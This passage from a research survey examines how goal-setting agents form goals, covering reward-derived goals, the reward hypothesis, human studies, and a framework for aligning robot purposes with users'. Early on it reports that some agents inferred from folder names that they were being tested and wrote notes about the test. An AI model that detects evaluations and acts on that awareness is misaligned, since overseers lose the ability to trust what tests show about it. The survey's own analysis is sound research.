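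The best support for the familiar-text explanation is that the goals involve subjects common in human writing, such as calculators, palindromes, hearts, constellations, bowling and the Ship of Theseus. The agents may also have used their surroundings as a cue for what kind of text to produce. Before Cloos and colleagues isolated the agents from the rest of the computer, some agents inferred from the names and arrangement of folders that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what was being tested.

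Cloos and colleagues argue that replaying memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, because the agents acted in a new world and learned things there that later improved their results. Their argument is convincing about methods but weaker about goals. No agent could have memorised how to throw a block onto the Spire in mid-jump, since even the designers didn't know it was possible. But bowling is a familiar goal, even if the agent needs new knowledge to knock down the pins. The agents' experiments fall in between. An agent may well have memorised the idea of testing a surprising throw from something like an explorer's diary, but the throw that surprised it happened on the island, and the result of the test changed what it did afterwards.

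## Whether rewards produce goals or goals produce rewards

An agent that pursues goals also receives rewards, and either could come first. If the robot arm gets a reward whenever the lamp lights up, that reward may make "lamp on" its goal. Or the arm may adopt "lamp on" as a goal first, and a lit lamp becomes rewarding as a result. Autotelic agents seem to work the second way, because the goal-achievement function R_g rewards only the goal that the agent is pursuing. But something has to make the agent adopt that goal, and it may well be another reward.

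### Goals as summaries of rewards

In *Where do goals come from?*, Rolf and Asada (2014) argue that rewards produce goals. They define a goal as a set of equally acceptable world states that an agent, in a certain situation, wants to achieve through its own action. "Get more reward" is not a goal by this definition, because it specifies no level of reward that counts as success. A wish for a sunny day isn't one either, because the agent can't bring it about.

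Rolf and Asada consider three kinds of signal from which an agent could learn its goals, and they eliminate two. A teacher could supply correct goals, but that would not explain how an agent forms goals by itself. The agent could look for patterns in its observations, but how often an outcome occurs doesn't show whether it is desirable to the agent. That leaves reward, the most primitive form of value. RIG is a partial counterexample, since it draws its goals from patterns in past images. Rolf and Asada could reply that these images aren't desirable until the program rewards the agent for approaching them. That is true, but RIG computes this reward from the goal, so the goal can't have come from the reward.

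An agent also needs to detect the effects of its own actions, which Rolf and Asada call self-detection. To tell whether it has reached a ball, the agent has to locate both the ball and its own hand in the same coordinates. Rolf and Asada therefore argue that an agent must learn goals and self-detection together.

Latent Goal Analysis (LGA) is their method for doing this. It assumes that the reward has the form

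r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e_c(c) + e_a(a)

Here c is the context, meaning what the agent knows before it acts, and a is its action. The function h picks out the goal in that context, and f gives the outcome of the action. The first term is highest when the outcome matches the goal. The term e_c covers how good or bad the context is whatever the agent does, and e_a covers the cost or benefit of an action in any context, such as effort. An engineer normally writes down h and f and computes the reward from them. LGA works backwards from the reward:

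1. The program describes the context and the action by two lists of features, which can be raw measurements or functions of them, such as squares.
2. It fits the reward with a weighted sum of products of two features. The weights form a matrix K, with one block for pairs of context features, one for pairs of action features and one, K_ca, for pairs that mix the two. With suitable features, such a sum can approximate any continuous reward function as closely as desired.
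3. It sets the unmixed blocks aside. Only K_ca can make the best action depend on the context, so the goal has to come from there.
4. A singular value decomposition splits K_ca into independent patterns and ranks them by their influence on the reward. The program keeps the strongest n, which become the axes of the space in which it compares goals with outcomes.
5. It looks for two matrices, H and M, such that HᵀM equals the part of K_ca that it kept. H turns context features into a goal, and M turns action features into an outcome.
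6. The squared distance between goal and outcome also contains terms that involve only the context or only the action. The program chooses e_c and e_a to correct for these, so that the total matches the reward.

Such matrices always exist, so Rolf and Asada conclude that goals can explain any reward function. This makes LGA widely applicable, but if every reward function has a latent goal, finding one doesn't show that the agent had a goal as well as a reward.

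LGA applies directly only to one-step problems, in which the agent sees a context, acts once and receives a reward. For longer tasks, it can analyse a value function Q(c, a), which predicts the total future reward, but it doesn't learn that function. An arm that has to fetch a stick before it can move a toy would first need good predictions of the long-term reward from each action. By then it could already choose worthwhile actions, so the goal would emerge late in learning. Curiosity rewards also fade as the arm learns, and a goal that the program kept deriving from such a reward would disappear with it.

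### Latent goals in practice

Rolf and Asada tested LGA on extrinsic rewards, using records of about 1.6 million visits to Yahoo's front page from one day in October 2011. The context was 116 yes-or-no features of the visitor, the action was the choice of which of 49 news teasers to display, and a click on the teaser earned a reward of 1. LGA placed visitors and articles in the same space. A visitor's "goal" was a position that presumably reflected their interests, and articles near it were good choices.

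The researchers scored each method by the clicks its choices would have earned, as a multiple of the clicks from random choice. With five or more dimensions, LGA scored over 2.25, rising to over 2.3. A standard method, which multiplies the two positions instead of measuring the distance between them, needed eight dimensions to pass 2.15. However, LGA scored 2.06 with no dimensions, when it favoured the most popular articles. The goals therefore added fairly little to a policy that ignored the visitor. The researchers also could not check what the goals were about, because Yahoo had anonymised the data.

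Their other experiment used an intrinsic reward. A simulated arm with three joints shared a scene with an object, and its reward measured how much was visible in its field of vision. A view of the hand and the object close together gave a higher reward than a view of either alone. The learner received the object's position, the hand's previous position and two numbers of pure noise, and had to learn which of these mattered. A separate algorithm, goal babbling, then practised reaching the learned goals, adding some random variation to its attempts and learning from whatever outcome it got.

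In five trials of a million steps each, the learned goal came to represent the object's position and the learned outcome the hand's position. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no better than guessing the average, the errors were about 0.05 for the object and 0.2 for the hand. The hand eventually touched the object every time, although nobody had programmed the arm to reach for anything.

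Rolf and Asada call this reward "task-unspecific", which is only partly right. Its formula doesn't mention reaching, but the reward was highest when the hand and the object were together, so reaching was already the best way to earn it. They also gave the learner both positions as ready-made coordinates and fixed the goal space at two dimensions. The experiment shows that an agent can turn a preference implicit in its rewards into an explicit goal, but LGA supplied only the goal's description and a measure of success. The commitment to pursuing the goal came from goal babbling.

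### One reward, several goals

A single reward function can have more than one latent goal. Suppose c is the position of a ball along a line, a is the position to which the arm moves its hand, and the reward is −(c − a)². The natural reading is that the goal is c. But the same reward also equals

−(2c − a/2)² + 3c² − (3/4)a²

Multiplying out either version gives −c² + 2ca − a². In the longer version, the goal is 2c, the outcome of action a is a/2, and the remaining terms are e_c and e_a. With the ball at c = 3, the two readings compare as follows:

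| | Goal read as c | Goal read as 2c |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the goal | 3 | 6 |
| Best action | 3 | 3 |
| Outcome of the best action | 3 | 1.5 |
| Action that would reach the goal | 3 | 12 |
| Reward for that action | 0 | −81 |

The best action is a = c in both cases, because the reward is the same. But if the goal is 2c, the arm can behave perfectly without ever reaching it, because that requires a = 4c. H and M in the decomposition are single numbers here, and their product must be 1, so they could be 2 and 1/2 just as well as 1 and 1.

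Rolf and Asada recognise that the solution isn't unique and propose a rule for choosing one. The program should pick the decomposition with the smallest coefficients in e_c and e_a, so that the distance between goal and outcome explains as much of the reward as possible. The rule selects goal c, which leaves no remainder, over goal 2c, which leaves 3 + 3/4 = 3.75.

The rule gives a less obvious answer when the reward penalizes effort. Suppose a designer wants the hand to reach the ball but also subtracts a² for effort, so that the reward is −(c − a)² − a². The best action is then to stop halfway, at a = c/2. With the designer's intended goal, c, the coefficient left in e_a is 1. But the reward also equals −(c/√2 − √2·a)² − c²/2, which leaves a coefficient of only 0.5. In this version, the arm reaches its goal exactly by stopping halfway. The rule selects this version, and so misses the goal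 the designer intended.

The answer can depend on units. If the program measures c in centimetres but switches a to millimetres, the same reward becomes −(c − a/10)² − a²/100. The designer's reading now leaves only 0.01, while the halfway reading still leaves 0.5, so the rule now selects the designer's goal instead, although the arm and its behaviour have not changed. Using the same unit for both would avoid the problem here, but contexts and actions often have no common unit. For example, one may be a position in an image and the other the angle of a joint.

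The rule therefore doesn't settle which goal an agent has, though it can help choose a goal to act on. An arm that used 2c to guide its movements, as goal babbling does with its goals, would overshoot the ball badly. For an arm that only maximises the reward, there may be no fact about which reading is correct, because all the readings lead to the same actions. The goals lead to different actions once the agent stores one of them and uses it to guide its movements.

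### Rewards for imagined states

LGA derives goals from received or predicted rewards. *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) describes a broader account, proposed by Giovanni Pezzulo and Cristiano Castelfranchi, in which the agent evaluates actual or imagined states against its drives, or some other reward mechanism, and forms goals from the results. A robotic arm with a drive to keep its battery charged could imagine being plugged in, recognise that this would satisfy the drive, and make it a goal before it had ever found a socket.

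On this account, imagination can provide the content of a goal, while the drive makes it appealing. This helps explain goals outside the agent's experience, although it leaves open why the agent imagines one state rather than another. Botelho and colleagues point out that the account also assumes an earlier motivator. It explains how goals form only in agents that already have drives.

### The reward hypothesis

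In 2004, Richard Sutton formulated the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward. If this is true, reinforcement learning can in principle handle any goal.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which it holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They then ask when a Markov reward, one that depends only on the agent's most recent observation and action, can express these preferences. It can do so if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

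- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if the arm prefers lighting the lamp to moving the ball, it still does so when both options carry the same chance of leading to some third outcome instead.
- Continuity: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
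- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1.

The first four are the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that each history h has a number u(h), its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Bowling and colleagues added the last condition, which makes it possible to build up the utility one step at a time:

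u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

Here t·h is the history h with the step t in front of it, and r(t) is the reward for that step.

Most objections to the hypothesis involve goals that violate one of these conditions. A person who can't rank justice against mercy, yet isn't indifferent between them, violates completeness. An arm that judges every gamble by its worst outcome violates independence. It prefers lighting the lamp to doing nothing, but becomes indifferent once both options carry the same chance of breaking the lamp. Continuity rules out absolute priorities, such as an arm's refusal to accept even the smallest chance of breaking the lamp in order to move the ball.

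*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode only goals whose values are comparable and commensurable. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) makes a related objection to the "reward-is-enough" hypothesis, which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed to explain intelligence as a whole. The paper disputes their view that methods keeping several objectives separate are solutions for special cases.

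Temporal γ-indifference excludes some goals about sequences, such as an arm's goal of lighting a lamp exactly once. Lighting the lamp is better than doing nothing, but if the lamp was already lit in an earlier step, doing nothing is better. Adding the same first step to both options reverses the preference, which multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 can't do.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that no Markov reward can express certain tasks in certain environments, and provides efficient algorithms for checking whether one can express a given task. For example, suppose a robot arm meets red and blue balls at random and has to push them all in the same direction. Because either direction is acceptable, a Markov reward would have to make left and right equally good for each color. An arm that pushed red balls left and blue balls right would then score just as well, even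 though it fails the task.

These last two examples are less of a problem if the reward can depend on the agent's whole history. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four conditions are then enough, because the reward for each step can be the change in utility. But the agent might need a complete memory of its past to compute this reward.

The hypothesis doesn't establish whether rewards or goals come first. Bowling and colleagues start with preferences and construct a reward, while Rolf and Asada start with a reward and construct a goal. We can't tell from these constructions whether an agent started with a reward or a goal. The two groups also mean different things by a goal. The readings with goals c and 2c rank all actions identically, so they express the same preferences and would count as one goal for Bowling and colleagues. They differ in the description of the outcome, z_g,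 which a preference ordering doesn't contain.

### Goals that make outcomes rewarding

Experiments on people provide more direct evidence that goals can produce rewards. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) tested whether people learn from abstract images as they do from familiar rewards. The images were new to the participants and became relevant only because they matched a goal. They still substituted for rewards when people learned from the outcomes of their actions, and they produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits.

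The preprint *Executive modulation of brain reward systems endows goals with value* reports that people's learning from goals correlated with their performance on a separate test of executive function, the abilities people use to keep instructions in mind and control attention. This fits the idea that an outcome becomes rewarding because the person is holding the goal in mind, but a correlation can't prove it.

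In most studies of choice, people try to pick the best option, so the most rewarding option is also the one that fits their goal. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019) separated the two by sometimes asking people to identify the worst option. In three behavioural studies and one brain-imaging study, how well an option fit the goal explained both choices and brain activity better than its reward value did. The paper also reports separate signals of expected reward. Adopting a goal therefore seems to give options a new kind of value without erasing the value they already had.

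In both sets of experiments, however, the researchers assigned the goals. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, points out that someone who follows instructions may not value success for its own sake. They may instead want to feel capable, avoid boredom, impress the experimenter or simply comply. If so, the value of success comes from an earlier motive, not from the goal. It is hard to tell from reward-like brain signals whether people value success for its own sake, because success valued only as a means would probably produce these signals too.

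### Games and needless costs

People also invent goals that nobody assigns to them. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of one supermarket's car park. Presumably he did not value most of those spaces until he had the goal.

To study such goals, Davidson and colleagues showed people a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a single-player game with a score. They collected 98 games and translated each one by hand into a program. Every program specifies how to play and how to calculate the score, and may also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends. Running the program on a record of someone's actions produces their score, so the program serves as a goal-achievement function.

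These functions can measure much more than the distance to a target. In one game, the player throws a block onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. The score depends on a sequence of events, so a Markov reward could express it only if the agent's observations included a record of earlier events.

Of the 126 structures the researchers counted in the games, the five most common made up almost half of all occurrences, while 63 appeared only once. People also relied on common sense about physics. Their games involved throwing balls and stacking blocks, but never stacking balls.

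Davidson and colleagues then built a program that generates games. It learned a fitness function from 89 features of each game by comparing the human games with randomly corrupted versions. It then changed and recombined games, keeping the fittest one of each type. One hundred people rated a selection without knowing which games came from the program. For types of game that the human participants had also invented, the ratings of human and generated games didn't differ significantly on any of seven measures, including fun, creativity and human-likeness. People found the program's games of other types harder to understand, less fun and less human-like than the human games.

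The generator has no intrinsic motivation and doesn't play its own games. Its fitness function favours games that resemble human ones, not outcomes that benefit a player. Each scoring rule was created with its game and didn't summarise an earlier reward for putting blocks on desks. This is good evidence that a goal can define its own reward, but weaker evidence about why people adopt goals, because the researchers had asked for games.

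Children's play suggests that people pursue such goals even at a cost. Chu and Schulz (2023) argue in *Not Playing by the Rules* that people at play overturn their usual preferences and incur seemingly unnecessary costs. *Exploratory play, rational action, and efficient search* reports three studies with children aged four and five. The children inferred that someone was playing when they saw that person incur unnecessary costs, and they incurred such costs themselves to achieve arbitrary rewards. Diggs-Galligan, Chu and colleagues add in *Explore, Exploit, Create* that the value of information can't account for the richness and variety of play.

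Whether extra time or effort is needless depends on what the child values. A child who hops to the door on one leg gets there more slowly but may enjoy the difficulty. A theorist can always add such a reward to explain the behaviour, so the studies can't prove that no earlier reward produced it. But they make it implausible that the particular goal is a summary of that reward, because hopping, walking backwards and many other ways of getting to the door would all satisfy a general liking for challenges.

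### What makes an agent adopt a goal

The reward that a goal creates can't explain why the agent adopted the goal, because the reward doesn't exist until the agent has adopted it. The arm may have adopted "lamp on" to serve another goal, such as finding the ball in the dark, but then the goal of finding the ball needs an explanation too. Either this chain of goals never ends, or it ends in something that the agent didn't adopt to serve another goal.

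A standing motivation can end the chain of goals chosen to serve other goals. A robot arm that selects goals by learning progress may choose "lamp on" because its success rate at it is changing, without ever having adopted progress as a goal. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes a similar arrangement for people, in which they weigh the costs and benefits of possible goals while selecting one, but progress towards the goal dominates what they value once they have engaged it. If this hypothesis is right, rewards help to determine which goal a person adopts, and the goal then determines what the person finds rewarding.

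On this answer, a reward precedes the agent's adoption of a goal but need not determine the goal's content. An agent rewarded for learning progress can pursue "lamp on" in the morning and "ball in the corner" in the afternoon, and neither goal summarises the progress signal. Rolf and Asada's claim is stronger, because LGA derives the goal's content from the reward. LGA suits stable rewards, such as the one for a full field of vision, better than signals that shift from one goal to another.

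An outcome can also stay valuable after the original reason for valuing it is gone. Rigoli describes a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, in which rats learned to associate a signal with sugar water. The researchers then made the sugar water unappealing by giving it together with a chemical that made the rats ill. Even so, the rats pressed a lever that produced only the signal. Rigoli concludes that they had come to value the signal for its own sake. If so, the chain of reasons ends with the signal, and its value comes from the rats' past rather than from anything else they still want. The experiment tested a simple signal, not a goal that the rats set themselves, so it shows only that learning can produce new ends.

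Botelho and colleagues try to produce goals without any earlier motivation. One component of their agent, the executor, only follows the rules in its program. Another, the observer, monitors the executor and infers goals that would make sense of its behaviour. An adopter can then use these goals to guide what the agent does next.

They tested the agent in a simulated world with three blocks and four places on a table. The executor always stacked the blocks with A on B and B on C, starting from 120 different arrangements. The observer identified the goal as follows:

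1. It recorded each state as a list of facts, such as "A is on B" or "place 2 is clear".
2. It removed facts that never changed, such as "A is a block".
3. It compared the final states of all the runs and kept only the facts they had in common.

The stack could stand anywhere, so the goal did not include facts such as "C is on place 1". It consisted of three facts: "A is on B", "B is on C" and "A is clear". The observer also learned what each move requires and changes, and that B has to be on C before A is on B. Given the goal and the descriptions of the moves, a planning algorithm stacked the blocks more efficiently than the executor, which in one run had used two moves where one would have been enough.

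The observer found this goal without computing novelty, progress or reward, but its method is ambiguous in much the same way as LGA is. Botelho and colleagues acknowledge that "A is clear" may be a by-product rather than a goal, since the top block of a finished stack is always clear. They also supplied the standard of success, because every run succeeded and the observer knew when each had ended. If the executor had stopped at random moments, the final states might have had nothing in common.

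The agent therefore discovered a goal without any motivation, but discovering a goal differs from adopting it. Botelho and colleagues note that a system may use goals to interpret its behaviour without letting those goals influence that behaviour. The planner pursued the goal only because the researchers had passed it on, and they had also written the rules that made the executor stack the blocks.

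## Whether goal formation can be separated from motivation

The program that watched the blocks being stacked discovered a goal without having any motivation. Whether this separates goals from motivation depends on what kind of separation is meant.

Goals and motivation are *conceptually* separate if one can describe a goal without mentioning why the agent pursues it. They are *architecturally* separate if they are in different modules, so that an engineer can replace either one and keep the other. They are *causally* separate if changing the motivation does not change which goals the agent forms.

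Testing the causal sense of separation requires a time limit. Let G_T be the set of goals an agent has formed after T attempts. Causal separation holds for two signals, such as novelty and learning progress, if G_T has the same probability distribution under both when the agent's body, surroundings and the rest of its program are unchanged. The definition compares distributions because two runs with the same signal may end with different goals by chance.

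### One kind of separation without another

Goal formation and motivation are easy to separate conceptually because the pair (z_g, R_g) contains no motive. "Lamp on" describes the same outcome whether a robot arm seeks progress or picks its goals at random. An agent may well need a motive to commit to a goal, but an observer can describe the outcome without mentioning the motive.

In DIAYN, goal formation can be separated from motivation conceptually but not architecturally. After training, an observer can describe what a skill does, such as skill 1 putting the ball on the left, without mentioning mutual information. But an engineer can't remove the motivation and keep the goals, because the discriminator that rewards the skills also defines their goals.

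In Skew-Fit, by contrast, the preference for rare images depends on one number, the exponent α, which an engineer can set to 0 without changing the rest of the program. Goal formation still isn't causally separate from this preference, because α affects which images the next model is trained on, and so which goals it can generate.

Goal formation can be causally separate from motivation even when the two are not architecturally separate. For example, a robot arm might compute goals and motivation in one inseparable formula, in a room that contains only a lever and a lamp. Almost any signal that keeps the arm moving will eventually lead it to light the lamp and store "lamp on" as a goal. The motivation makes no difference to the goals because the room offers no others. Experiments in small worlds can therefore suggest a causal separation that would disappear in larger ones.

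### The purpose framework

In *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) worked out a particularly thorough architectural separation. They were concerned that a robot that sets its own goals may spend a long time learning things its users don't need, or do things its users don't want. To address this, they place a layer between what people want and the goals the robot forms. The framework is theoretical, and they illustrate it with imagined scenarios instead of experiments.

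Human purposes are at the top. They are what people want the robot to learn, do or avoid in any surroundings. The robot has its own version of each, called a robot purpose or "desire". The designer builds in some desires, called needs, such as keeping the battery charged. The robot acquires others, called missions, while it operates, for instance from spoken instructions. Curiosity also belongs in this layer, since a designer can build in a need to learn how to handle fruit. Goals come below desires, and each is specific to one place, such as a particular kitchen or shop.

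Two formulas connect the layers. Let f be a function that translates an observation o into a point in a more abstract space E, and let u give the utility of each point. The purpose P and the goal G_d in place d are then

P = {e in E : u(e) ≠ 0}

G_d = {o : f(o) is in P}

The goal is thus the set of all observations that translate into the purpose, and each observation inherits the utility of its point.

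The paper's main example is the purpose "sort fruits into different containers". Suppose that f returns 1 if each kind of fruit in the scene has its own container and 0 otherwise, and that only the value 1 has any utility. In a kitchen with apples, pears, a pot and a plate, two arrangements satisfy the purpose: apples in the pot and pears on the plate, or the other way round. In a shop with bananas, pineapples, a basket, a crate and a bowl, 3 × 2 = 6 arrangements satisfy it. The robot can use the same purpose in both places, and nobody had to think of bananas or crates when specifying it.

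The architecture is modular, because an engineer could replace f, u or the robot's sensors one at a time. But G_d depends on P, so if the user changes the purpose from sorting fruit to discarding rotten fruit, the goals change too. Baldassarre and colleagues keep the layers apart in the program so that people can control the goals through the purposes, which requires the goals to depend causally on the purposes.

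### Alignment, grounding and arbitration

The framework divides the task of keeping such a robot useful into four problems. One is acquiring the skill to reach a goal, which reinforcement learning usually addresses. The other three concern how the goal comes about.

The *alignment* problem is to match the robot's purposes to the human ones. Baldassarre and colleagues define a mission with a function that maps points in the robot's abstract space to points in the human's, but the robot lacks this function at the start. A designer can build the purpose in, though the result may not reflect what people wanted. A user can state it in words, which are ambiguous. Or the robot can infer it from examples of satisfactory outcomes, which takes the user time and requires the robot to generalise from a few cases. For example, a user may want the apples in the pot because guests will take pears from the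 plate, but ask only for sorted fruit. The robot can then sort the fruit as asked and still put the apples on the plate.

The standard of success also depends on what the user intends to do with the robot. Some users need only one outcome that serves the purpose, while others want the robot to master all of them so that they can ask for a particular one later. Suppose a robot always succeeds with one of the six arrangements in the shop and never with the others. It would score 1 if a single outcome is enough, but 1/6 if its competence is averaged over all six.

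The *grounding* problem is to turn a purpose into goals for a particular place. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that the robot recognise the objects, decide which ones the purpose concerns and generate candidate arrangements that would satisfy it. Goals form in this step, but the framework does not specify how. A stored image, a generative model or a language model could supply the candidates, with the purpose as a filter.

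The *arbitration* problem arises because a robot usually has several purposes. Romero, Bellas and Duro, in *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, also treat balancing as part of designing a robot's purpose. In the framework, each purpose i has a priority π_i, and when purposes are compatible the robot can add up their weighted utilities:

U = π_1·u_1 + π_2·u_2 + …

A purpose's priority determines how much it matters, and its utility determines which outcomes serve it. Baldassarre and colleagues advise settling conflicts between purposes by changing only the priorities, because changing the utilities would distort the ranking of outcomes within a purpose.

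They imagine a robot with a mission to be near a smiling person during the day, at priority 10, and a need to recharge, at priority 2. By day it keeps visiting people and risks running out of power. One night it passes a sleeping person on its way to the charger. The user then lowers the mission's priority to 5 and assigns a negative utility to approaching people at night. The robot now recharges by day when it has to and leaves people alone at night.

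With the weighted sum, the robot prefers charging to a visit only if charging has more than 10/2 = 5 times the visit's utility. After the change, 2.5 times is enough. The lower priority would therefore work only if an almost empty battery made charging that valuable.

The negative utility changes what the mission requires, while the lower priority leaves P, and so G_d, unchanged. Priority therefore seems to be the only part of the motivation that doesn't affect the goals, at least as the formulas define them.

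(The scenario also exposes a flaw in the formulas. P contains every point whose utility isn't zero, so it includes outcomes to avoid. The simplest reward that Baldassarre and colleagues propose is 1 for any observation in G_d, which taken literally would reward the robot for disturbing the sleeper. Another reward they give, u(f(o)), keeps the minus sign.)

### From spoken purposes to drives

*From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) describes a system that turns a user's spoken or written purposes into motivation for a robot. The system uses language models to interpret the user but not to control the robot.

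1. A language model restates the user's request and asks questions about anything unclear. The user can also supply a picture of the intended result, which another model describes in words. The user decides when the robot has understood.
2. Another instance of the language model divides the purpose into missions, each a desired end state with a weight.
3. A further model writes a drive for each mission. A drive is a formula that returns zero when the robot has fulfilled the mission and rises smoothly as the situation departs from it.
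4. The drives enter the robot's motivational system, which rewards the robot for reducing them. The robot finds out for itself which goals and skills do so.

For example, the drive for the mission of moving a red apple to the right side of a table was max(0, 0.5 − x), where x is the apple's position. The drive is 0.3 at x = 0.2 and 0 when x is 0.5 or more.

The same formula describes the outcome, through the point where it reaches zero, and supplies the urgency, through its height. Only the weight could change without also changing the described outcome or the route towards it. Even the weights did not purely express importance, because the prompt made them increase from one mission to the next to indicate the order of the steps. Picking up the red apple had a weight of 0.2, moving it to the right 0.4, picking up the green apple 0.6 and moving it to the left 0.8.

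These drives can't simply be combined in a weighted sum like the one in the purpose framework. The drive for having an apple in hand is at least 1 whenever the hand is empty. Suppose both apples are in the right places, at 0.7 and 0.3, and the empty hand is directly above the green one. The weighted sum is then 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.88. If the hand instead holds the green apple at 0.3 while the red one lies unsorted at 0.2, the sum is only 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.14. A robot that minimised the sum would therefore keep holding the green apple instead of finishing the job. The drives make sense only if the robot treats the missions as steps to complete in turn.

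Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tested the dialogue with three purposes: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets and stacking cylinders by size. They wrote 15 vague requests for each, such as "Place the apples where they belong", and measured how close the system's final description came to an ideal one on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. After talking to the user, the system produced descriptions that were consistently much closer to the ideal, with or without a picture. Pictures mainly shortened the dialogue, from an average of 4.5 rounds to 3. Without a dialogue, pictures helped significantly with the apples and the baskets but did not replace the user's answers.

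An expert then judged the missions and drives. The missions were valid for all three purposes when the system worked from the ideal descriptions, and more often valid after a dialogue than without one. The system had more trouble producing valid drives. It failed in 6 of 15 attempts for the stacking task, mostly because the description was still ambiguous. Repeated runs on an ambiguous description tended to produce different drives, so the researchers suggest asking the user more questions when the drives differ.

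The researchers ran the whole system on a robot that had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials each, the robot consistently needed three or four iterations to achieve the purpose, which was close to the minimum. They found the drives more direct than novelty alone on the same task.

This does replace one motivational signal with another, so it supports architectural separation. It does not test causal separation, because the researchers counted iterations and did not compare the goals the robot formed. Novelty was also at a disadvantage, since the drives contained a description of the task and the novelty signal did not.

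### How a signal shapes later goals

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, contrast two ways of building goal-conditioned agents. In one, goals and motivations come from an external reward. In the other, used in research on intrinsic motivation, goals come from intrinsic motivations, and rewards come from those motivations together with success at the goals. Goals depend on a signal of value in both cases, but the descriptions only cover how engineers derive one part of a design from another. They do not show how much the goals would change if the engineers changed the signal.

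The main argument against causal separation is that, through feedback, a motivational signal that only chooses among existing goals can change which goals exist later. The signal influences which goal the agent practises, practice determines what the agent experiences, and in many systems the goal space is learned from that experience.

Two arms with the same program and the same table show how this could happen. Both start with the goals "ball at the right edge" and "lamp on", and each attempt starts with the ball on the left and the lamp off. Both have put the ball at the right edge 399 times and lit the lamp 24 times. Their success with the ball has just risen from 30% to 50%. The lever has a loose contact, so their success with the lamp stays at 50% however much they practise. One arm selects goals by learning progress and the other by novelty. Both use the signals and the 20% share of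 even draws from the earlier table of selection rules.

Each arm makes 100 attempts, and for simplicity the selection probabilities and success rates stay the same throughout. The arms then train the same representation learner on the final images of those attempts. Suppose the learner has room for just one feature and keeps whichever varied most, a crude version of what an autoencoder with a short code does. The expected results are:

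| | Arm that seeks progress | Arm that seeks novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at the ball | 90 | 26 |
| Attempts at the lamp | 10 | 74 |
| Images with the ball at the right edge | 45 | 13 |
| Images with the lamp lit | 5 | 37 |
| Variance of the ball's position (0 or 1) | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Variance of the lamp's state (0 or 1) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Feature that the learner keeps | Ball | Lamp |
| Goals available afterwards | Ball left, ball right | Lamp off, lamp on |

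The two arms now have no goals in common, although they differed only in their selection signal. The difference also reinforces itself, because the arm that seeks progress no longer has a goal about the lamp. It therefore lights the lamp only by accident, and its next batch of images makes the learner even less likely to represent the lamp. Giving this arm the novelty signal now would change how often it practised each ball goal but would not restore the lamp goal. The goals still reflect the old signal, even though the modules are as easy to exchange as before.

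The outcome depends on the assumptions. If the learner had room for two features, both arms would keep the ball and the lamp, and the signals would affect only how well each arm represented the two objects. Keeping all the old images would make the arms diverge more slowly. The example shows how causal separation can fail, but not how often it fails in real systems.

The purpose framework contains the same mechanism. In the scenario with the person and the charger, G_d contains every observation that would serve the purpose, but the robot stores high-utility states as goals only if it has experienced them. While the mission has priority 10, the robot seldom visits the charger by day and has few chances to store goals that involve it. Changing the priority does not change the definition of G_d, but once the robot is learning, the change affects which of those observations it stores as goals.

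The effect could be larger in agents that keep rebuilding their representations. *Open-Ended Learning* (2018), by Stéphane Doncieux and colleagues, describes an agent that starts with low-level perceptions and actions and repeatedly redescribes them in more suitable terms, with intrinsic motivations playing a key role. In each round, the signal can again affect what the agent is able to represent.

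Motivation can affect goals indirectly, through the data, or directly, through the learner. A defender of separation could reply that the signal in the two-arm example works only through experience, as the position of the furniture does. Had both arms received the same 100 images, the learner would have kept the same feature for both. This is right about RIG, where the effect is indirect. In Skew-Fit, however, two values of α can produce different models even from identical images, and in the touch model the estimate of success acts directly on the goal descriptions. Both kinds of effect violate causal separation, but they call for different remedies.

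The feedback is probably weakest where the goals come from outside the agent's experience. A language model that proposes goals has learned from human text, which no later signal can change. Removing the description of Eko as curious made no clear difference to the range of the island agents' activities. But the feedback returns when the model reads a record of what it has already done or trains on its own tasks.

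### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would pair each of several goal generators with each of several motivational signals. The generators might be a fixed list, a store of visual changes, an autoencoder that retrains on new images and a language model that reads the agent's record. The signals might be random choice, novelty, learning progress and a drive derived from a user's purpose. Every combination would need the same robot, the same surroundings and the same number of attempts. Ten runs for each of the 16 combinations would total 160, which is feasible in simulation but a lot for a physical robot.

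The goals themselves are the important thing to measure. Suppose both arms from the example reach their own goals 90% of the time. Comparing their skills would show no difference, even though one arm has learned only about the ball and the other only about the lamp.

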